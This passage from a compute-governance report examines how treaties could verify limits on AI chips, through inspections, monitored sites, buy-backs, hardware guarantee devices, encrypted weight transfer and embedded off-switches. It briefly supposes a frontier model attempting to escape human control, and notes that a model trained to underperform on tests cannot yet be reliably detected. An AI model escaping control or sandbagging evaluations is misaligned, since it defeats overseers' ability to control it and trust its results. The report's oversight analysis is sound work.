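| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report applies the same formula to finding compromised devices as they leave the factory. There, n is the number of compromised devices and the fraction is the share of all devices that inspectors test. The formula gives the probability that inspectors test at least one compromised device, but the footnote wrongly describes it as the probability that they test none. The footnote's worked example correctly gives inspectors who test one device in 1,000 a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

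The number of checks depends mainly on how small a share of missing chips the inspectors have to detect. The size of the register hardly affects it, unless the register is very small. If a state has 2 million registered H100s, 135 checks would probably detect a shortfall of 44,000, the example limit for a race between rivals. To detect a shortfall of 880, the limit for a particular dangerous capability, inspectors would need about 6,800 checks.

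The formula also assumes that inspectors draw chips at random from the whole register, which requires a lot of travel. Suppose 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, and one site has secretly sent all 1,000 of its chips elsewhere. Inspectors who check 30 chips at each of ten sites make 300 checks but have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting the empty site. Drawing 299 chips at random from the whole register would give them a 95 per cent chance, but it would send them to about 95 sites.

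Inspectors will also find innocent mistakes. If 1 per cent of register entries are out of date, 299 checks will turn up about three discrepancies, and someone has to investigate each one before the inspectors can call it a violation. Accurate records therefore make inspections cheaper and more informative.

### Moving chips to monitored sites

Chips are easier to inspect when they are kept at fewer sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared, continuously monitored facility. States couldn't spread their chips across more sites than inspectors can handle, and they might have to ensure that inspectors could reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours.

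The treaty would leave ownership of the chips unchanged. Large data centers could stay where they are if inspectors can secure and monitor them. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The limit of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as computing speed. A cluster is covered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This can be the stricter test for older chips. It takes about 50 A100s to match the computing speed of 16 H100s, but only 16 of the 80 GB A100s to reach the memory limit.

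An appendix to the treaty sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The last column below shows how long a cluster would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit above which the treaty bans training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilization, so their times are about 40 per cent of those from the 16-bit formula used earlier.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Monitoring in place by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
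|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

Monitoring of the smallest clusters in each row starts before they could finish a banned run. The largest have more opportunity to finish one. A cluster just under 10,000 could finish eight before Day 10, although its owner would have had to report the cluster on Day 1. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives states 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, including the smallest.

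The two-year schedule is more realistic. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Most chips are in large facilities, so inspectors could be monitoring the majority within days and still be looking for small clusters a year later.

Monitoring inside a declared facility could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs. If these measures couldn't rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

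For undeclared sites, the treaty allows challenge inspections, in which a state has 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Each country could face up to 20 a year. However, an inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

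### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors can also make chips less useful for training by slowing the connections between them. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, the servers had to exchange 140 GB of corrections at each training step. Over a 400-gigabit link, common in modern data centers, this takes about three seconds. Over an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection it takes three hours, so a run of 10,000 steps would spend about three and a half years on exchanges alone.

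Serving customers requires much less bandwidth. A 100-megabit connection can carry about 12 million characters of text a second, far more than one server can generate. A facility could therefore divide its chips into small groups, each big enough to run a model, and connect the groups only by slow links. Inspectors would then check the cables and switches, without learning anything about customers' data.

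Slow links are a weaker barrier than this example suggests, because researchers have developed training methods that exchange far less data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled these methods and concluded that a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site would not by itself prevent banned training runs. His results for the largest runs extrapolate from smaller published experiments and show efficiency falling steeply as the number of sites grows. He recommends also limiting memory, tracking individual chips, examining financial records and encouraging whistleblowers. The treaty limits memory for this reason.

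*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that distributed training methods don't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and predicts that the largest companies will keep their lead because they can adopt the same methods. A limit on cluster size should therefore come with a limit on how many small clusters each state may leave unmonitored. If the parties can tolerate only 880 unverified H100s, 55 permitted clusters of 16 would use up the allowance.

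### Sealing chips that are switched off

A chip that is switched off needs much less supervision than one in use. Inspectors can disconnect a rack, seal it and return at random to check the seals, without having to judge what any program is doing. Scher and colleagues see this as a fallback until better monitoring technology is ready. They hope engineers could retrofit old chips with secure monitoring in one to two years, if the chips were already being tracked and the technology existed. Storing chips rather than destroying them keeps that option open.

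The owner loses a chip's income while it is in storage. In the earlier example, a year of new H100 capacity cost $3,000 to buy, so storing 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $300 million a year in lost use. Stored chips also lose value as newer ones improve, so after three or four years they may be worth little.

Storage does little to prevent breakout if the chips stay in the same building. A state that broke the seals on a million H100s would alert everyone, but once the chips were operating, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Keeping essential parts elsewhere would slow it down. Scher and colleagues mention moving key equipment to third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the treaty, or installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

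### Objections to the treaty's reach and cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think these drawbacks are justified because they see a high probability of human extinction if companies build AI far beyond human abilities. Someone who thinks that risk is remote will find the treaty hard to justify, however good its rules on chips are.

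Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, in reply to the objection that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. Their argument is right for a treaty that tries to prevent a fixed capability.

Others worry that the treaty would give governments too much power, since it would concentrate AI hardware in monitored facilities and track researchers. Supporters reply that the alternative is worse, because one company could end up controlling a superintelligent system with very little public oversight. Even if they are right, some parts of the treaty may be unnecessary. A higher threshold, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents, would exempt most universities and small companies, but it would also allow larger secret training runs.

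The opposite criticism is that the treaty is too lenient, because it leaves the chips intact. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country wanting to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI systems, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter breakout. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and hand over or disable its clusters during that time. But a state leaving to use its chips has little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues note that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

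### Buying and exchanging old chips

Retirement is the only one of these measures that permanently reduces breakout capacity. Governments could buy the chips. If the US government took them by force, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. Scher and colleagues also suggest buying broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for secret use.

The cost depends on what an old chip is worth. The hardware costs in Rahman's model imply a price of about $7,000 for an A100 with 80 GB of memory. This is an assumption for a model, not a market quotation, but it allows a rough estimate for 100,000 chips:

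| Basis of payment | Per chip | For 100,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip in Rahman's model | $7,000 | $700 million |
| The same chip with its share of the server | $11,500 | $1.15 billion |
| Cost of replacing its computing capacity | $3,600 | $360 million |

The last row uses the earlier illustrative price of $12,000 per H100-equivalent and counts an A100 as 0.3 H100-equivalents. An owner who could buy new capacity at that price should accept much less than $7,000, unless new chips were scarce or the owner valued having a chip that nobody could monitor.

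Buying 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over three months, would cost a government $700 million. Fitting network cards to the same number of chips would cost about $187 million under the earlier assumptions. Buying the chips is nearly four times as expensive as upgrading them, but it removes the need to inspect them and the risk that they are used in a breakout.

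Purchase works better for selected older chips than for the whole stock. If the United States had to reduce its stock from 14.4 million H100-equivalents to 320,000, buying the rest at $12,000 each would cost about $170 billion. Owners would probably want more than $12,000, because most of those chips would be recent and in demand.

Exchanging old chips for equipped ones gives owners a stronger reason to take part. About 12,000 equipped chips as powerful as Nvidia's B200 could replace 100,000 A100s. At $12,000 per H100-equivalent, plus 10 per cent for the flexHEG, they would cost about $400 million. They would also draw roughly 14 megawatts instead of 40, which matters to a company short of power. Owners should have to hand over the old chips before switching on the new ones, because otherwise the exchange could temporarily increase their unverified compute.

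Any voluntary programme will attract the least worrying chips first. Owners will gladly sell broken or unprofitable chips, while someone planning a secret project will keep theirs. Paying according to tested performance would avoid overspending on scrap, but only a deadline backed by penalties would reach the owners who don't want to sell.

### Destroying chips and preventing leaks

A buy-back works only if the chips stay out of use, so the draft treaty would have inspectors supervise and certify their destruction, and would ban salvaging or reselling parts without permission. Inspectors would first have to confirm each chip's identity. If a chip no longer works, they would have to examine it physically, because it can't provide an attestation and its serial number may be fake.

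Repair shops are a likely source of leaks because they have a legitimate reason to collect faulty chips and spare parts. Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor these shops along with the black market. Even a small leak could give a secret buyer more chips than the limit of 880. If 10 per cent of a million registered chips left service each year and 1 per cent of those went to the buyer instead of being shredded, the buyer would gain 1,000 chips a year.

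Resale creates a similar risk each time a chip changes hands. Under the treaty, the supervisory body would have to approve every transfer, and inspectors could watch the chips leave one site and arrive at the other. The draft is weaker on chips sold in small numbers. States would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone assembles a cluster from loose chips, because registering every small sale seemed excessive. Governments that wanted a tighter system could buy back small lots or require owners to sell only to monitored facilities.

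Retirement programmes add to the number of chips in transit. Sending 100,000 chips to a central plant means moving about 12,500 eight-chip servers, any of which could disappear on the way. Destroying the chips on site, with inspectors present, would avoid most of that risk.

### Could inspections make flexHEGs unnecessary?

If inspectors can supervise old chips well enough, states might not need to put flexHEGs in new ones. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that inspections, whistleblower rewards and intelligence work could make flexHEGs "entirely unnecessary" if the main states trusted each other enough to accept less secure and less private verification. Many of these methods would also be available sooner.

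A main argument for flexHEGs is that they would protect secrets, since opening AI development to inspectors could help rivals copy each other's technology. Under one draft treaty, for example, a developer would have to show international staff all of its code and data before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. Inspectors couldn't take any data away, but they could remember what they had read.

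Inspecting enough sites is more practical for large data centers than for small ones. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts is of the same order, even if there are now more. Assigning two resident inspectors to each, as the United States does at nuclear power plants, would take about 1,000 people. Inspecting thousands of small sites would be much harder, which is why the treaty moves their chips first.

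How much inspections threaten secrecy depends on what the agreement allows. If old chips may only run existing models, inspectors can limit the network links and count the chips without learning much of value. If developers may keep training frontier models on them, inspectors would have to see the work that companies and governments most want to hide, and few rivals are likely to trust each other enough to allow that.

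## Phasing in equipped chips and running a mixed fleet

Inspections, upgrades and buy-backs can keep old chips under control for a time, but a lasting system depends on replacing them. Equipped chips would arrive gradually, so many data centers would run them alongside old chips for years.

### From commercial feature to international rule

Petrie and colleagues sketch a three-stage path. Companies first add security features to chips because customers want to protect their models and data. A government then makes those features a condition of some sales, such as sales to countries where it fears smuggling. Later, major governments decide they have to coordinate, and an international body develops the design into a general requirement.

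Each stage prepares for the next. Commercial use exposes design flaws while little depends on the device, and requiring it as a condition of sale gives manufacturers a reason to produce it in volume. The United States could set such conditions for its own exports even if no other state trusted the hardware. IAPS likewise sees export controls as a chance to test verification methods for later international agreements.

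So far, only some of these measures are in place. Attestation is on the market, but Nvidia's new condition for foreign cloud companies concerns where chips are, not what they compute. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal of the January 2025 US AI Diffusion Framework, which was Petrie and colleagues' example of a sales condition. Metering on the chip, proof of training and hardware off-switches are three of the mechanisms that a treaty would most need, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed all three as research projects.

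The steps depend on one another as follows. The lead times come from the estimates given earlier and from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which puts the lead time for a chip registry at less than a year.

| Step | What it depends on | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Register new chips at sale and take a census of old ones | A legal duty on makers and owners | Under 1 year |
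| Add firmware checks to old chips | The register, and updates signed by each maker | About 1 year at best |
| Seal and retrofit the largest sites | The register, inspectors and a device that both sides accept | 1 to 4 years |
| Sell equipped chips | A trusted design, redesigned chips and supervised factories | 1 to 4 years |
| Stop selling unequipped chips | Enough equipped chips to meet demand | Once supply is sufficient |
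| End exemptions | Replacements that every party can buy | Another 2 to 3 years at recent growth |

The redesign should begin at the same time as the register, because it may take the longest and the census would not help with it. Firmware checks have to wait for the register because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the owner of a chip nobody has located can decline the update. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar order, with chip identities and a registry first, then a chain of custody, then safeguards on the chip.

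### A rushed start after an incident

Governments might not have time for this sequence. Petrie and colleagues imagine a scenario in which a serious misuse of AI, or a frontier model's attempt to escape human control, persuades governments to act at once. They would then deploy whatever verification hardware already existed in the leading developers' data centers, and soon at other sites, in case those developers were running secret projects elsewhere. Because nobody would have supervised the production of these devices, experts from each side would take random samples apart and compare them with the design documents.

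The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on inspectors and monitored sites, so it could start with no equipped chips. It would halt AI chip production wherever the parties couldn't track the output. This is drastic, but at the sales rate estimated for 2026, each month of continued production adds nearly 3 million H100-equivalents to the legacy stock.

A rushed start would control existing chips sooner, but with worse devices than a gradual start would produce. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand covert attacks by states, although weaker ones might take only months. During a gradual start, unequipped chips could accumulate while engineers perfect the replacement. Governments could reduce this risk by registering chips now and agreeing in advance on emergency measures, such as which sites to inspect first and who may order a production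 halt.

### Where the first equipped chips should go

If equipped chips are very scarce, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using them only to evaluate finished models. An equipped device would run a test, hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer, and sign the result. Ten NVL72 systems, equivalent to about 1,800 H100s, could probably run many such tests, whereas a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 320,000 H100s. However, a test covers only the models that the developer submits, and there is no reliable way yet to detect a model trained to underperform.

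Frontier training sites are the next priority for an agreement about an AI race. Equipped chips there could certify how much compute and data went into a model. If the certificates accounted for nearly all of a site's capacity, they would also show that the site had not done a large training run in secret. Other states could then check that every publicly available model matched a certified run. A company would have little reason to pay for a secret model it could never release, though a government might want one for its own use.

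Aarne and Petrie see less value in enforcement at these sites while legacy chips remain plentiful, because a developer willing to break the rules openly could move the work to those chips.

Approved inference sites, which run finished models for customers, matter most if the aim is to prevent theft or misuse. They need a lot of hardware. A developer that split its compute as OpenAI did in 2025 would need about as much equipped capacity for serving models as for developing them. Otherwise, it would have to copy its protected models onto legacy chips. To protect a few dangerous models, it therefore makes more sense to equip both the training and inference sites for those models than to equip every training site first.

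### Moving models between old and new chips

Anyone who copies a trained model's weights (its parameters) can run the model or train it further. Equipped chips could control copying like this:

1. The receiving device sends a signed statement of its identity and firmware, along with a public encryption key.
2. The sending guarantee processor checks the signature and whether the rules allow that device to receive the model.
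3. If they do, it encrypts the weights so that only the receiver can decrypt them, and records the transfer. Otherwise it refuses.
4. The receiver applies the same rules before passing the weights on.

Aarne and Petrie call the result a "logical wall" around the trusted devices. A thief who copied the encrypted file from a disk or network couldn't run it on a legacy chip, remove its safeguards or fine-tune it for a forbidden purpose.

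Some legacy chips can attest to their state, so the rules could let them receive less sensitive models. But because an attacker might extract such a chip's secret key, the most powerful models should stay on equipped chips.

The wall has no effect on a model trained wholly on legacy chips, because its weights never pass through a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie would combine the wall with other evidence that nobody is doing large training runs outside it. The wall also cannot recall models that are already public. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights.

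A protected system also has to release information to be useful, so a legacy cluster could train a new model on answers collected from it. Petrie and colleagues describe another loophole, in which a developer trains several specialised networks separately, each below the compute limit, and later combines them into a larger system. They expect the small size of the networks to limit the combined system's capabilities, and suggest that regulators look for many similar training runs happening at the same time.

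If the rules let smaller models leave equipped chips unencrypted, owners could improve them on legacy chips. Petrie and colleagues think the gain is unlikely to exceed what ten times more compute would provide. By that estimate, an agreement meant to keep models below the level of a 10^26 FLOP training run should let only models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP leave unencrypted.

Training jobs shouldn't mix equipped and old chips, because the equipped chips' logs would omit the work done on the old ones. A data center with both could put them on separate networks, with the equipped chips in one of the encrypted clusters that Petrie and Aarne propose. Inspectors could watch the remaining links between the networks. The old chips could still run open models, scientific simulations and other work that doesn't need protected weights.

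### Making equipped chips that rivals trust

A sceptical state can't rely on an equipped chip if the factory could have built in a secret way around the rules. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each major bloc at the production sites, machines locked to the approved design, and tests by someone other than the manufacturer. Chips would go to randomly chosen test facilities and then to randomly chosen customers. If a saboteur put 1,000 compromised chips into a batch of 10 million, a buyer who took a tenth of the batch would receive only about 100 of them.

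States also have to trust the design. Adapting a commercial design would be quicker, but it may contain weaknesses that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rival blocs could design a device together, or each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results.

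Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. Building each other's guarantee processors would be dangerous, however, because a hidden flaw in the licensing system might let one bloc disable the other's chips.

### States that keep making unequipped chips

Even under an enforcing agreement, a state with its own chip factories could leave gradually by restarting production of unequipped chips. Other states would probably have time to react, because a frontier chip factory is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that covert factories can't make frontier AI chips today, but that covert production could become feasible if simpler chips were enough for dangerous work.

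Small-scale open production is the more immediate problem. One per cent of production would be 800,000 H100-equivalents in a year when the world adds 80 million. The parties could register these chips at the factory and count them towards the state's limit on unrestricted compute. The draft treaty would also let its governing council cap annual AI chip production, and would create a presumption against selling chips and manufacturing equipment to states outside the agreement.

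The right response depends on why the state refuses. If it distrusts a foreign guarantee processor, a second processor from its own bloc may help. If export controls prevent it from buying equipped chips, the other parties will have to supply some. Aarne and Petrie also suggest spreading the supply chain across countries so that no bloc can make frontier chips alone. No state has a complete domestic supply chain now, but a state that fears being cut off will try to build one.

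### Embedded off-switches

New generations of chips could also contain an off-switch within the silicon itself. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Every circuit would control some essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and would need regular permission to keep performing it:

1. The circuit generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority.
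2. The authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and increases its usage allowance, which then falls with every operation.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks its function. Switching the chip off also resets the allowance to zero.

An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit would take about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. In the main version, the circuits store no secret key for an attacker to extract. Petrie also suggests mixing several circuit designs on one chip, including some without cryptography, so that one flaw wouldn't compromise them all.

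This could make enforcement less dependent on a secure casing, but it wouldn't show what a chip had computed. An agreement that required proof of compliance would still need a guarantee processor. A thief who stole the licensing authority's keys could license any chip, and if every copy of the keys were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places, sharing control of them and using different keys for different batches of chips.

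The proposal is an untested design, and chipmakers would need years to build it into their chips. For existing chips, the closest substitute is a firmware licence, which is easier to attack.

### An illustrative three-year ledger

The following ledger illustrates how a mixed fleet might develop and is not a forecast. It assumes that the stock starts at 20 million H100-equivalents and doubles every year, and that no chips retire. Makers equip 25 per cent of new capacity in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and all of it in the third. Firmware checks cover 30 per cent of declared legacy capacity after one year and 60 per cent from the second year on. Owners leave 200,000 H100-equivalents undeclared throughout.

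| Millions of H100-equivalents | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped | 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 105.0 |
| Declared legacy, with firmware checks | 0 | 10.4 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Declared legacy, without checks | 19.8 | 24.4 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Undeclared | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **20.0** | **40.0** | **80.0** | **160.0** |
| Unverified (unchecked plus undeclared) | 20.0 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
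| Unverified share | 100% | 61% | 28% | 14% |

Unverified compute falls to 14 per cent of the total, yet there is slightly more of it after three years than at the start. The 22.1 million is about 500 times the example limit of 44,000 for a race between states. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results for the third year:

| Change | Unverified compute (millions) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1 |
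| Firmware checks cover 90% of declared legacy chips | 5.7 |
| Firmware checks reveal only location | 55.0 |
| All new chips are equipped from year 2 | 14.1 |
| Only half of new chips are equipped in year 3 | 38.1 |
| Total stock triples each year | 44.1 |
| 1 million H100-equivalents are never declared | 22.6 |

The firmware assumption matters most. A chip counts as verified in the ledger only if its checks show how the owner uses it, which would require workload records backed by licences or something similar. If the checks show only where chips are, unverified compute is two and a half times as high. The assumed coverage is also very optimistic, given how few chips Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers.

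The undeclared chips matter more to a secret project than their small share suggests. If one state held all 200,000, it could complete a run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, even if every declared chip had perfect firmware.

### Signs of failure

Rising prices for exempt chips may be a sign that buyers want to avoid the rules. A general shortage raises all chip prices, so regulators should compare exempt chips with equipped ones of similar performance. If the exempt chips cost more, a yearly fee could cancel the premium for ordinary owners. Inspectors should also check who is buying, and governments could tighten the cluster cap or bring forward the expiry date.

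**Refused updates** quickly undermine the plan. In the ledger, each additional 10 per cent of declared legacy capacity that goes without checks adds about 5.5 million H100-equivalents to the unverified total by the third year. Some updates will fail for technical reasons, so owners should get help and a deadline. Inspectors could disconnect and seal any chips still not updated by then. If most refusals come from one country, the cause is probably distrust of whoever signs the firmware. Outside review of the code or a hardware retrofit that both sides control might help in that case.

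Mismatches between the register and the chips actually present are inevitable, but repeated shortfalls at one owner or in one state deserve an investigation. The draft treaty requires an updated register at least every 90 days, so chips still missing at the next update could count towards that state's limit. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government might divert chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them. If the missing chips need licences, refusing to renew those licences would restore some confidence. Investigators would have to search for missing chips that don't need licences.

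**Missed deadlines** can do more harm than any of these. If makers again equip only half of new chips in the ledger's third year, they add 40 million legacy H100-equivalents, twice the starting stock. The agreement should set the consequences in advance, such as a production cap on unequipped chips and no extension of existing exemptions. If a security flaw in the new device causes the delay, makers shouldn't ship it just to meet the deadline, because they may be unable to fix the hardware later. It would be safer to limit production until they have a sound design.
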